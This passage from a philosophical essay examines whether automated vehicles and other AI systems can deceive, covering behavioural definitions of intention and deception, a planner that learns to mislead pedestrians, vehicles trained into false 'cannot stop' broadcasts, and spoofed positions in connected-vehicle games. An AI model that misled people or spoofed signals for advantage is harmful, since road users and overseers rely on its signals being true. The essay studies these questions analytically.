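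The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not show that only humans deceive. Mahon notes that the traditional definition is not restricted to persons and possibly applies to chimpanzees and dogs. The conclusion also does not show that some human deceives whenever a vehicle misleads somebody, since a loose wire can make a vehicle mislead everyone at a junction without anyone having planned it.

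### Deception that nobody intended

Some philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, hold that deception can be unintentional, and Mahon names several others. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) make the same case for machines in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, which is about robots designed to interact with people.

One of their examples is Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use to calm older people. Its manufacturers did not try to make anyone believe that it was a real seal. Critics of the Sharkeys had argued that Paro deceives nobody, because deception requires someone to create a false belief intentionally. The Sharkeys reply that if an old man comes to believe the robot has feelings and cares about him, he is deceived, whatever its makers intended. They compare this to the way some people with dementia become convinced that a child's doll is a real baby, try to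 feed it, and give up their beds for it.

This view is attractive because a false belief can do the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Carson, in the book that Mahon reviews, explains that deception is harmful because people cannot pursue their ends effectively when they act on false beliefs. A pedestrian who steps out because she misunderstood a car is in equal danger whether or not anyone meant to mislead her. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) recommends studying robot deception through its effects on the recipient.

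But if deception doesn't require intention, it is hard to stop the word from covering every illusion. Suppose a car slows down for a speed bump and a pedestrian thinks it is giving way to her. On the Sharkeys' view the car deceived her, because its behaviour caused her false belief. Their view also implies that a human driver who slowed for the same bump would have deceived her, and perhaps that the bump did too, whereas most people would say that she made a mistake.

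The Sharkeys could limit their view to the appearance and programmed behaviour of robots, their main concern. This would exclude red light and speed bumps, but also the doll, which they offer as evidence for the general claim. It would not exclude the car, because its slowing down was programmed. They could instead require that the false signal tends to benefit its sender, an idea they mention in connection with camouflage and mimicry in animals. But one cannot tell whether the sender benefits by looking only at the person deceived.

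Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. The Sharkeys do not think every deception is wrong. They judge whether it is wrong by its likely effects on individuals and society, so their case for regulating robots depends little on whether a mistaken impression is called "deception" or "misleading". The first premise still holds as an account of what "deception" ordinarily means. But it would be a poor guide to road safety if an engineer inferred from it that misleading behaviour is harmless when nobody intends it.

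### Whether a machine can intend anything

The second premise is open to question because whether a machine can have intentions depends on what intentions are, and there is no agreed answer. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that researchers have used the concept to design artificial agents for decades without settling on a formal definition, and that a standard textbook's authors called the attempt "the road to hell".

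On one view, no machine of the present kind could qualify. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) recounts the philosopher John Searle's position that the mind's capacity to be about things has a biological origin. For Searle, a machine could think only if it had the same causal powers as a brain. If he is right, the second premise is true of every car on the market, however it drives.

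Daniel Dennett took the opposite approach. His "intentional stance" means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player uses this strategy when she expects the computer to protect its queen because it "wants" to win. Dennett held that a system, whatever it is made of, really has beliefs if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) describes how traditional AI research adopted this attitude. Researchers ascribe knowledge and goals to a program to explain its behaviour, and treat the mechanism behind it as a separate matter.

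The stance makes it easy to say that a car "wants" to reach the station and "believes" that the road is clear. Deception requires more, because a deceiver has to want another party to believe something. The observer must therefore ascribe to the car an attitude about somebody else's attitude. *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018), an article by the roboticist Ronald Arkin for Technology and Society, quotes Dennett's remark that a drawback of "higher-order intentionality", which means having attitudes about attitudes, is the opportunity for deception. Few people would find it useful to describe a car's cruise control in that way, so for such a system the second premise holds even on Dennett's terms.

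### Reading intention off behaviour

An observer can always attribute wants to a machine. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test that could show such an attribution to be wrong. Under their test, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

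In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The definition therefore covers what Bob acted to achieve, but not what he merely foresaw. It also covers the steps toward a goal. A robot that operates an espresso machine to fetch coffee intends to operate the machine, because it would skip that step if the coffee were already made.

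The formal version compares two policies, where a policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative, and Y the outcome in question. In simplified form, the main condition is:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when Y is fixed as it would be under π

Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of outcomes satisfy the condition, which keeps irrelevant side effects out of Y. They give a second version for observers who do not know the agent's goals, in which the observer fixes the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. The two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under any such change to its surroundings and switches only when it strictly gains by doing so.

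An experiment with the video game CoinRun illustrates the method. A program controlled a character that started at the left end of a level, and in training the coin was always at the right end. The trained program seemed to be going for the coin. But when researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the character ran on to the end of the level. By this test, the program had not intended to get the coin. A second program, trained with coins in many places, would have looked the same as the first on the original levels, but it changed its route when the coin was moved.

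*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses similar tests to define belief and deception. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the claim is false, and the second agent believes it but the first does not.

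They apply this to a game in which a defender is strong nine times out of ten, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak one. The defender scores 2 for not being attacked and 1 for acting according to its type, which for a weak defender means retreating. The attacker cannot see the defender's strength and attacks only those who retreat. A weak defender therefore scores 1 if it retreats and 2 if it bluffs by standing its ground. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the weak defender would score 3 by retreating, so it would stop bluffing. The purpose of the bluff was to prevent the attack, and it counts as deception under the definition.

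These definitions bring back the word that Fossa and colleagues wanted to avoid. By Sahbane and colleagues' test, the roadside computer at the junction held a false belief, because it acted as though it had observed a late car and would have chosen a different plan if it had observed that there was none. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that the test captures what people ordinarily mean by belief.

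The definition of deception also requires the deceiver to intend less than the ordinary one does. The bluffing defender has to intend only the attacker's decision, whereas an ordinary deceiver has to intend the false belief, at least as a means. This makes no difference in the game, because the attacker's belief consists in how it would act, but it can matter with people. If a car blocks a pedestrian's path to make her wait, and she happens to misunderstand why it is there, her misunderstanding is not part of the plan, just as the damage to Alice's car was not.

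Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to "a very broad range of systems". These seem to include a thermostat, which turns the heating off if the room is guaranteed to be warm anyway. The definition can also give the wrong answer for a more complicated system. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, it refused because the added sentence made the request look dangerous. A change in behaviour is evidence of an intention only if the observer has changed nothing else that affects the system's behaviour.

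### What a driving system would need

To deceive in something close to the ordinary sense, a driving system would need to model what another road user believes, not just predict where she will walk. Suppose two pedestrians stand at the same kerb, and only one of them saw the car change lanes. A system that models beliefs would predict different behaviour from each of them, while one that only extrapolates from position and speed would not.

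The system would also have to prefer that the belief be false, in the sense that it ranks a plan higher because the other person has the facts wrong. It need not value falsehood for its own sake, and most human deceivers don't either. A swindler wants money and would get it honestly if that were as easy. Finally, the system should change its conduct when deceiving no longer helps it, since otherwise the misleading behaviour may be a habit or a fault.

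None of these is sufficient alone. The thermostat changes what it does once the room reaches the set temperature, and a car might model pedestrians' beliefs only in order to correct them.

A car with a faulty indicator can mislead a pedestrian without deceiving her. Suppose a relay sticks, and the left light flashes while the car goes straight on. A pedestrian further along the road expects the car to turn off before it reaches her, and steps out. Her belief is false and could kill her, but nobody intended her to form it. The car has no model of what she believes, and the light would flash in the same way on an empty road. If the owner had noticed the fault and left it because other drivers now kept their distance, Chisholm and Feehan's deception by omission would apply to the owner, but still not to the car.

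The second car is programmed to feint. Its programmer has noticed that pedestrians step out when a car approaches at a steady speed, because they expect it to stop. So he adds a rule that the car speeds up for one second whenever someone stands within two metres of the kerb. A pedestrian at the kerb concludes that the car will not stop and stays where she is, but it would have braked if she had stepped out.

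This is deception in the full ordinary sense, and the programmer is the deceiver, because he intended pedestrians to believe something he knew to be false. The car satisfies none of the conditions. It still speeds up if the city puts up a railing so that nobody can cross there, and it speeds up for a man who is looking at his phone and cannot notice. Arkin and colleagues reported that robots in their experiment had deceived an observer about their route. The behaviour was coded by hand, and Sharkey and Sharkey likewise hold the programmer responsible for the deception. Sætra calls robots of this kind vessels of deception rather than deceivers, according to *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023). The attacking car in Fossa and colleagues' overtaking simulation follows a fixed formula, so it too would at most be a vessel.

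The programmer could add a line that cancels the feint when the car detects a railing. The car would then change its conduct in one case where deceiving gains nothing, and under the behavioural definition it might already count as having an intention. That seems too generous, because the car would still speed up if the obstacle were a parked lorry, which the programmer had not thought of. Ward and colleagues add the qualification that ascribing intent is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent, and a car that adapts only to railings fits that model poorly.

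The third car performs the same manoeuvre, but nobody wrote a rule for it. Its planner compares several ways of driving past the kerb. For each one, it estimates what the pedestrian will expect the car to do and how she will respond, then adds up the seconds lost and the risk of a collision. Suppose the car approaches steadily. She expects it to stop, so she crosses, and the car loses 6 seconds. If the car speeds up briefly instead, she expects it not to stop, so she waits, and the planner counts the wasted energy and extra braking as equivalent to 1 second lost. The planner therefore chooses to speed up, but keeps a plan to brake in case she steps out anyway.

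With a railing guaranteeing that she waits, the steady approach loses no time and the burst still loses 1 second. Counting each lost second as −1 utility, the burst scores −1 and the steady approach 0, so the planner drops the burst. This fits Ward and colleagues' condition, so the car intended her to wait. An observer can test the role of her expectation separately. If a sign has already convinced her that cars do not stop here, or if she is looking at her phone, the burst would not change what she expects, and the planner drops it. Her belief was therefore a means to making her wait rather than a side effect.

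The planner also scores best when the pedestrian falsely believes that the car will not stop. If she expects it to stop and it would, she crosses and the car loses time. If she expects it not to stop and it would not, she could be hit if she misjudges and steps out. If she expects it not to stop but it would, she waits, and the car would still stop if she stepped out. Nobody had to program a preference for deceiving people, because it follows from a score that counts time and collisions but not honesty.

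Such a planner is imaginary, but its parts are plausible. Sarkadi and colleagues survey software agents that deliberately deceive by modelling what another party thinks, and a robot whose designers based its deceptive movements on human ones. None of these is a vehicle. A driving system that learned its behaviour from data might also have no readable record of what the pedestrian expects. Engineers would then have to rely on varying details such as the railings and phones. As Ward and colleagues note, that works only if the observers can make enough such changes and describe the situation in the same terms as the system.

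The second premise is therefore true of the car with the faulty indicator and the one with the script. Whether it is true of the planner depends on which theory of mind one accepts. A follower of Searle will insist that "what she expects" is only a number in a computer's memory, and the car's behaviour cannot refute this. But the same number explains why the car sped up for one pedestrian and not for another, which is much of what people want to know when they ask about someone's intentions. The planner comes closer to ordinary deception than anything at Chen and colleagues' junction, so the claim that driving systems do not deceive is safer when made about particular designs than about all machines.

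### Deceiving without being to blame

A three-year-old who hides a biscuit behind her back and says she has eaten it may well deceive her father. He will not hold her responsible as he would an adult, because she hardly understands why it is wrong. In the same way, a machine could be able to deceive without being responsible for it.

Sharkey and Sharkey deny that robots can be responsible, because even an autonomous robot does only what people have programmed or trained it to do. They say the same of robots that developed deceptive signals nobody had coded, since humans still set up the situation and the goal. This argument has force when applied to responsibility, but it is weaker as an argument that robots do not deceive, because how a system acquired an ability does not determine whether it has it, just as a con artist who was taught to deceive people still deceives them.

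A con artist can refuse to deceive and can be asked to explain himself. A car's planning software cannot recognise that a pedestrian is entitled to rely on how the car approaches her. Its makers could add a penalty for misleading people, but the software would treat this as one more factor to trade off against travel time. It cannot regret anything, and its owner or manufacturer would pay any fine.

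Timaite and Castelle warn that describing AI systems as agents can help companies shift blame to their products. The second premise offers some protection, since a manufacturer can hardly blame a car that cannot deceive. But it is risky to make accountability depend on a disputed claim about machine minds, because the protection would disappear if people became convinced that some later planner had intentions. It is safer to hold the makers responsible for the feint whether or not the car counts as a deceiver.

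Deception can also benefit someone other than the deceiver. Sarkadi and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Castelfranchi, distinguish an agent that its principal uses to deceive from an agent that deceives autonomously, and they note that the autonomous kind can still act for its principal's benefit. The scripted car is the first kind, and the planner is arguably the second. The planner's passenger benefits by arriving 5 seconds earlier and may never learn that the woman at the kerb could have crossed.

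## Deception without intention: false signals and strategic driving

The planner at the kerb came close to ordinary deception because it kept an estimate of what the pedestrian expected. Many animals mislead each other without such an estimate. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, although few would say that the female intends to give the male a false belief.

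### Four levels of animal deception

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Mitchell divided animal deception into four levels. At the lowest level, an animal cannot help misleading others, like a butterfly whose hind wings have markings that look like a head. At the second level, the animal performs a fixed act when it detects another animal. One cichlid fish in Lake Malawi lies still as if dead, then attacks the scavengers that come to feed. The third level involves trial and error, and a common example is a mockingbird that feigns an injury to draw a predator away from its nest. At the fourth level, the deceiver recognises what the other animal believes, as a chimpanzee may do when it misleads others to keep them away from food.

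These levels also apply to the cars at the kerb. The scripted car, which speeds up whenever someone stands near the road, resembles the cichlid, while the planner is more like the chimpanzee. A car would fall between them if its software had learned that speeding up keeps people on the pavement but did not represent what anyone expects.

The ordinary definition of deception fits only the fourth level comfortably. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, write that most biologists replace the deceiver's intention with its interests, usually measured by survival and reproduction, and the false belief with a misleading signal. Most versions of this definition require the signal to benefit the sender and harm the receiver. A stricter version counts a signal as functional deception if it misinforms its receiver and exists or persists because the misinformation benefits the sender.

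The benefit separates deception from error, as intention does in the ordinary definition. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys sometimes give a predator alarm when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys from food. A capuchin that makes the same call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator also misinforms its listeners, but only by mistake.

### Misinformation as a change in probability

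The word "misinforms" still seems to require a mind that can be wrong, but the philosopher Brian Skyrms found a way to avoid this requirement. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008), a draft of a book he published in 2010, starts from a game devised by David Lewis. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and the payoff to both depends on whether the act suits the state. The signals have no meaning at first but acquire it when the two players settle into a pattern, which they can do without a mental language.

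For Skyrms, a signal carries information if its use changes the probabilities of the states. The information that a signal m carries about a state q is

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q | m) / P(q) ]

where P(q) is the probability of the state before anyone sends a signal, and P(q | m) is its probability given that the sender has sent m. The result is positive if the signal makes the state more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. As Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, reports, Skyrms speaks of deception when a sender systematically sends misinformation and gains by it at the receiver's expense.

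### An invented junction

In a hypothetical example, a hundred connected vehicles approach a junction without traffic lights, and each meets another vehicle on the crossing road. Twenty cannot stop in time and broadcast "cannot stop". Of the other eighty, twenty broadcast the same message because it gets them priority.

| | Send "cannot stop" | Send nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot stop | 20 | 0 | 20 |
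| Can stop | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Before any message, there is a 20% chance that an approaching vehicle cannot stop. Twenty of the forty vehicles that send the message cannot stop, so the message raises that chance to 50%. If the sender can stop, the message has lowered the probability of the actual state from 80% to 50%, which is −0.68 bits on Skyrms's measure and therefore misinformation. If the sender cannot stop, the message has raised the probability of the actual state from 20% to 50%, or +1.32 bits.

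In models like this one, "belief" means only such a probability and a rule for updating it. If the crossing vehicle's software stores 0.5 as the probability that the other vehicle cannot stop, and uses that number to choose what to do, it "believes" to degree 0.5 that the other vehicle cannot stop. The rule is Bayes' theorem, which here means dividing the number of vehicles that send the message and cannot stop by the total number that send it.

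Whether the false senders gain depends on how the crossing vehicle responds. Suppose waiting delays it by 6 seconds, and driving on in front of a vehicle that cannot stop is as bad as a 20-second delay, given the hard braking and risk of damage. It should then wait whenever the chance that the other vehicle cannot stop is above 30%, because 0.3 × 20 = 6. At 20% it would drive on, and at 50% it waits. The false message therefore gets its sender through the junction first, and the crossing vehicle loses 6 seconds that it would have saved with accurate information. The false senders broadcast the message because of this gain, so the twenty messages are functional deception, whether a person wrote the rule or the software learned it.

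The gain disappears if too many vehicles send the false message. With 46 false senders, about 70% of the messages are false, but the chance that a sender cannot stop is still 30.3%, so waiting is still worthwhile. With 47, the chance falls to 29.9%, and crossing vehicles should ignore the message, even when it comes from one of the twenty that really cannot stop. Godfrey-Smith bases his own account of deception on this effect. Some uses of a signal keep it going because receivers benefit from responding to them. Other uses would destroy the signal if they became common, and he counts only these as deceptive. A male vervet monkey can hold off a rival with a fake alarm call only because alarm calls are, on the whole, worth heeding.

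### Faulty sensors and cautious settings

Suppose one vehicle's brake-temperature sensor reads too high. The software calculates that the brakes are too hot to work properly and broadcasts "cannot stop", although the vehicle could stop easily. The crossing vehicle waits, as it does for a false sender, and the faulty vehicle arrives sooner. But this gain does not cause the vehicle to send the message. It would send the message just as often if every other vehicle ignored it, so the message is an error.

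Artiga and Paternotte draw this line using functions, where something's function is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. On their definition, something is deceptive if its function is to misinform, or to keep a particular piece of information from someone, and if it succeeds in misinforming. A function can come from natural selection, as with the firefly's flash, or from somebody's intention, as with a screwdriver or a lie. The sensor's false readings did not get a function from either source.

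A fault can become deception without anyone deciding that it should. A fleet operator might use a tuning program that each month copies the settings of the vehicles with the shortest journeys to the rest of the fleet. If vehicles whose sensors read too high wait less at junctions, the program will copy their calibration. After a few rounds, much of the fleet will be sending false messages because those messages win priority. No engineer wrote a rule for sending them, and the program contains no data on what they mean.

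Whether a false message is deceptive depends partly on its history. If a mutation suddenly made part of an animal population misuse a signal, Artiga and Paternotte would compare it to a collective error, because the effect of the misuse would not explain how it had spread. By the same reasoning, a faulty software update that makes twenty vehicles send "cannot stop" does not deceive anyone on its first day. If the operator's tuning program then keeps the update because it saves time, the same messages become deceptive.

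A cautious manufacturer is a harder case. Its cars send "cannot stop" whenever the braking distance is in doubt, so some messages are false, and all the false ones favour the sender. The setting persists because it prevents collisions, so the messages are not functional deception. An authority with only the message logs might be unable to tell this manufacturer from a cheat. Faulty sensors would be easier to recognise, because across many vehicles some should read too low. The authority would need design records to tell caution from cheating, or it could stop giving priority to false messages and see whether the manufacturer kept the setting.

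### How a vehicle could learn to send false messages

Skyrms describes a simple form of learning in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to the rewards it has brought so far. In the invented junction, a vehicle that can stop can either send the message or stay silent. If both options start with a weight of 1, it sends the message half the time. Suppose its first false message saves 6 seconds. The weight for sending rises to 7 and the weight for silence stays at 1, so next time it sends the message with probability 7/8. If that message also saves 6 seconds, the weights become 13 and 1, and the probability rises to 13/14.

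The vehicle has now learned a false signal that nobody wrote, and its software does not estimate what other vehicles expect. The signal persists because misleading them saves time, so it counts as functional deception at Mitchell's third level. Such learning has happened outside traffic, where the robots that Sharkey and Sharkey discuss developed deceptive signals that nobody had coded.

Learning of this kind can also produce honest signals. Skyrms reports a proof that it leads to perfect communication with probability one in the simplest version of Lewis's game, which has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. But in that game the sender and the receiver always get the same payoff. At the junction they do not, and a designer who trains each vehicle to minimise its own travel time builds that conflict into the training. The learning rule adds the same weight for each second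 saved, whether the message that saved it was true or false.

### Two vehicles on crossing roads

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Deception for Advantage in Connected and Automated Vehicle Decision-Making Games*, modelled this conflict of interest with two identical automated vehicles approaching a junction without lights at 40 km/h. Each decides once, at a fixed distance from the junction, whether to keep its speed or yield. They risk colliding if one is less than 15 metres ahead of the other, which is the width of the road (10 metres) plus the length of a vehicle (5 metres). Each vehicle's score, or "utility", falls by 1 for each second of delay and by 10,000 for a risk of collision.

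If both vehicles know their exact positions, the one in front passes and the other waits. If the gap between them is g metres and both travel at v metres per second, the follower loses (15 − g)/v seconds. If the leader yields instead, it loses (15 + g)/v seconds. Reversing the order therefore always makes the leader lose more time than the follower gains.

Real sensors are imprecise, so Li and colleagues gave each measurement a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The leader can no longer determine with certainty that it is in front. Its "belief" in this model is the probability that the other vehicle has already decided to pass. Because a collision is so harmful, yielding is the better choice even when that probability is very small. For two vehicles that are almost level, their formula gives a threshold of about one in 7,400. Connection helps because averaging two independent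 measurements halves the variance, and a leader with better data can more often keep going.

The follower can gain by corrupting these data. It could announce that it has already decided to pass, or send a false position, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary measurement. Li and colleagues simulated a false position with an offset of 20 centimetres, which shifts the shared average by 10 centimetres and leaves its spread unchanged. They placed the follower between 0 and 20 metres behind the leader and averaged 30 random trials for each scenario that involved uncertainty. With the false position, the leader yielded over a wider range of gaps, and collisions became more likely at gaps near 15 metres, where it is unclear whether the vehicles are in conflict. In their analysis, the follower gains, the leader loses, and total utility falls below that of unconnected automated vehicles.

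How much this matters depends on how far apart the vehicles are when their order is reversed. A 20-centimetre offset should reverse the order mainly when the vehicles are nearly level, and a reversal then does little harm. At a gap of half a metre, the follower saves 1.3 seconds and the leader loses 1.4. The extra collisions are more serious, but 30 trials are too few to measure a rare event. If each trial had a 1% chance of a collision, about three-quarters of 30-trial sets would include none.

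Any follower in this model gains by sending a false position. Li and colleagues conclude that vehicles would stop relying on each other's messages and go back to their own sensors, as they do at the invented junction once 47 vehicles send false positions. The simulation is evidence of an incentive, but it does not show that a driving system would discover the false position on its own, because the researchers chose the offset by hand.

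### Misleading a driver for her own good

Some false signals might help the person who receives them. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, studied external human-machine interfaces, which are displays on the outside of an automated vehicle that show other road users what it is about to do. In their scenario, a human driver wants to turn left across the path of an automated vehicle that is going straight. They took 484 such encounters between pairs of vehicles from video of a junction in Shanghai and estimated the payoffs that best explained which vehicle went first. Their model predicted these choices with 83.3% accuracy. They then calculated when a false display would lengthen the time between one vehicle leaving the point where the paths cross and the other reaching it.

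This happened in 40 of the 484 encounters (8.3%). In 28 of them, the automated vehicle was going to pass first but displayed that it would yield. The model predicts that the driver will still give way in these encounters, and that she will brake harder because she expects the automated vehicle to slow down. In the other 12, the automated vehicle was going to yield but displayed that it would go first, and the driver, who was going to turn anyway, accelerated harder to get clear. Among encounters with a margin of less than 3 seconds, the false display raised the average margin from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the automated vehicle went first, and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds when the driver did.

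The driver's "false belief" in Liu and colleagues' paper is simpler than an updated probability. When the display shows that the automated vehicle will yield, the simulated driver assumes that it will accelerate at the average rate of the vehicles that yielded in the video. She also accepts every display as true. This makes the method fragile, because a real driver who trusted the display might turn in front of a vehicle that was not going to stop. Liu and colleagues say it is imperative to avoid failed attempts.

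They also tested the displays on 24 licensed drivers in virtual reality. Twelve of the drivers had no warning that a display might be false. Their average margin was 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 seconds with one that was always truthful, and 3.40 seconds with one that sometimes misled them, so most of the improvement came from having a display. The other twelve were told beforehand that the display might be false. They rated their trust in it at about 5 out of 10, compared with about 8 in the first group. The two vehicles also took longer to clear the junction than with no display. Liu and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles disclose their intentions early and truthfully.

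The false display is a problem for definitions of deception that require harm to the receiver. If it works, the driver is safer, so it is not deception under Skyrms's definition. Artiga and Paternotte argue that deception requires neither harm to the receiver nor benefit to the sender. People tell white lies to spare others' feelings, and experiments have found people willing to tell a lie that leaves them slightly worse off and helps someone else a lot. Animals may sometimes do something similar. Adult pied babblers lead their fledglings away from predators with a call the fledglings associate with food, even when there is no food.

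Artiga and Paternotte's definition does count the false display as deception, because its designers would have meant it to misinform. This seems right, since a driver who later learned that the car was never going to yield would probably say she had been deceived, even if the display had made her safer.

Benefit still matters when nobody designed the signal to mislead, because something else must explain why the signal persists. But the benefit need not go to the vehicle that sends it. If a taxi company trains its vehicles to minimise the fleet's total travel time, one taxi might learn to send a false message that delays itself by 5 seconds and saves three others 4 seconds each. The fleet is better understood as the "sender" that benefits here.

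### Does the account count too much?

Godfrey-Smith objects that, by Skyrms's measure, some true signals count as misinformation. A vehicle might broadcast "turning" without giving the direction, at a junction where left, right and straight on are equally likely. If it is about to turn right, the message raises the probability of a right turn from a third to a half, but it does the same for a left turn. Since the vehicle isn't going to turn left, the message counts as misinformation. If the vagueness also benefits the sender and harms the receiver, the message counts as deception.

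Skyrms accepts this result. In one of his examples, which he calls universal deception, the sender uses one signal for two states and earns 10 instead of 2, while the receiver earns 8 instead of 10. Godfrey-Smith replies that a sender who gives less information than it could has not deceived anyone. The example is not deception by his own test either, because the sender always uses the signal in the same way, and no use of it would undermine the rest by becoming more common. The false messages at the invented junction would undermine the rest in this way, so the test counts them as deceptive, which suggests that the test is roughly right.

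Artiga and Paternotte's definition is also broad because it covers camouflage and its first condition includes keeping information from someone. Tinted car windows meet that condition, since people fit them partly to stop others from seeing in. But the definition also requires that somebody be misinformed, and a pedestrian who cannot see into a car is usually not misinformed about who is inside.

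However, a mongoose's feint and a burst of speed at a kerb are not messages in an established code, which is a reason to keep the definition wider than signals. *Deception as mimicry*, which refines the functional theory and answers some of its critics, argues that game theory has led philosophers towards the wrong definitions partly because it concentrates on deceptive signals. The functional theory has also influenced work on human deception. *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) abandons the idea that deception is a kind of manipulation, partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's arguments.

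### Explaining without blaming

A *Photuris* female deceives the males she eats, but nobody thinks she wrongs them. The functional account leaves out most of what a moral judgement requires, such as what the deceiver knew and whether the receiver was entitled to the truth. Artiga and Paternotte's version does not require harm either, so a display that protects a driver and a message that cheats her can both be deceptive. Calling a vehicle deceptive in this sense does not settle whether anyone did wrong, or who should answer for a false signal the vehicle learned to send.

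The best reason to use the word "deception" here, even though it sounds accusing, is that biologists developed their account of it to explain and predict behaviour, and the account can do this for vehicles too. It predicts that false "cannot stop" messages will spread at junctions where they win priority, and that they will stop spreading when other vehicles no longer respond. A sensor fault alone would give no reason to expect either. An engineer could make the same predictions with a neutral phrase such as "self-reinforcing false signal", and would lose only the comparison with animals.

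The account also helps in choosing a repair. A new sensor fixes the vehicle whose brakes seemed too hot. But if the fleet operator replaced every sensor, the false messages could still return within months, because its tuning program would keep copying whichever vehicles waited least.

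## How words such as "deceive" come to be used of machines

Engineers who could write "self-reinforcing false signal" usually write "deception" instead. *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension* (Fossa, 2021) offers an explanation, which also accounts for much of the position Fossa takes with Paparusso and Braghin in their chapter on interaction attacks, published three years later.

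Words for tools are inadequate to describe some machines. A hammer does nothing until somebody swings it, but a self-driving car can brake for a cyclist while its passenger is asleep. People describe such machines with words they used for the people or animals that once did the job. They say that a car drives itself, a chatbot listens, or an algorithm knows what they like. Fossa calls this semantic extension, which means applying words that belong to living beings to machines because of a similarity.

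Designers create much of that similarity on purpose. Fossa borrows Norbert Wiener's idea of an "operative image", a copy that performs the functions of its original whether or not the two look alike. A driving system, for example, can replace a chauffeur while looking nothing like one. Stories about lifelike machines, which go back to Homer's *Iliad*, also encourage the habit.

The parked car at Chen and colleagues' junction sends a false report that the receiver acts on, as a lying informant does. Unlike the informant, the car has nothing to gain. Saying that the car "deceived" the traffic signal conveys the similarity immediately but leaves the listener to work out the difference.

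### What comes with a borrowed word

Fossa does not want people to stop borrowing words. A city councillor who hears that some cars deceive traffic lights understands roughly what the problem is, which she might not if an engineer told her about adversarial offsets in the input data. An invented vocabulary would be clumsy, and somebody would still have to explain it in ordinary language. Designers need the borrowed words too, because nobody could have conceived of a self-driving car without thinking about human driving.

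Speakers who use a word such as "deceive" of machines may notice the similarity to humans and forget the difference. Fossa describes this as a slide from analogy to homology. In an analogy, two things are alike in some respects and unlike in others. In a homology, as he uses the term, one thing duplicates the other, so the same concepts fit both completely. The slide is easy to miss because the word is the same in both cases.

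One result is that people expect too much of the machine. They may believe it loves or cares about them, or trust it as they would a friend. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Fossa quotes, warns of "misassignations of responsibilities". Somebody who takes "deceitful vehicle" literally might look for the vehicle's reasons for deceiving, although only its owner had reasons.

Applying a word to machines can also change what it means when applied to people. Technical criteria are usually easier to measure than human ones, so the technical meaning may come to seem the scientific one. The 2019 paper on reputation schemes for vehicles measures "deception intensity" by counting a vehicle's false reports per unit of time. By that measure, a human driver who passed on three hoaxes in good faith would score as more deceptive than one who told a single lie in the same period.

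Research on chatbots already uses "deceive" more broadly than most people do. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, adopts a definition that does not strictly require the system to have a goal of producing false beliefs. Researchers disagree about whether such systems have beliefs or goals at all, and this definition lets them study misleading behaviour in the meantime. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) goes further and argues that the human-like cues that make a chatbot easy to use also deceive its users. It cites work by Zhan and colleagues in which the most frequent "deceptive behaviour" was giving over-simplified answers. By that standard, a teacher who tells seven-year-olds that the Earth goes round the Sun in a circle is deceiving them. Most people would say she is simplifying, and they might reasonably want to keep "deceive" for cases unlike hers.

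### How to borrow carefully

Some writers mark a borrowed word to show that they are using it in a special sense. Fossa lists "e-trust", "robotrust" and "TRUST" in capitals, as well as the common use of inverted commas. He finds such signals artificial, and he worries that writers will eventually drop the inverted commas and readers will take the word literally.

Fossa advises people to keep looking for differences. A writer who borrows a word should explain when it applies to the machine, how far it applies and what purpose it serves, and should consider how the new use affects the old meaning. He does not want to regulate how people talk, which he thinks would be pointless. For the parked car, it would be enough to say that it deceived the signal in the sense that its owner made it send a false position, on which the signal acted. This explanation belongs in the definitions of a technical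 report, though people in a control room need not repeat it.

The 2024 chapter follows this advice by accepting the label "deceitful" for engineering use and limiting what the label implies. Similarly, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in traffic, that automated vehicles have "functional analogs" of intention and character in their goals and driving styles, but are not moral agents in the human sense.

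The advice does not determine which differences matter. Followers of Searle and followers of Dennett would list different ones for the planner that speeds up at the kerb, because they disagree about whether it intends anything. Fossa would probably accept this, since he wants people to state their assumptions so that they can disagree productively.

### If everyone came to say it

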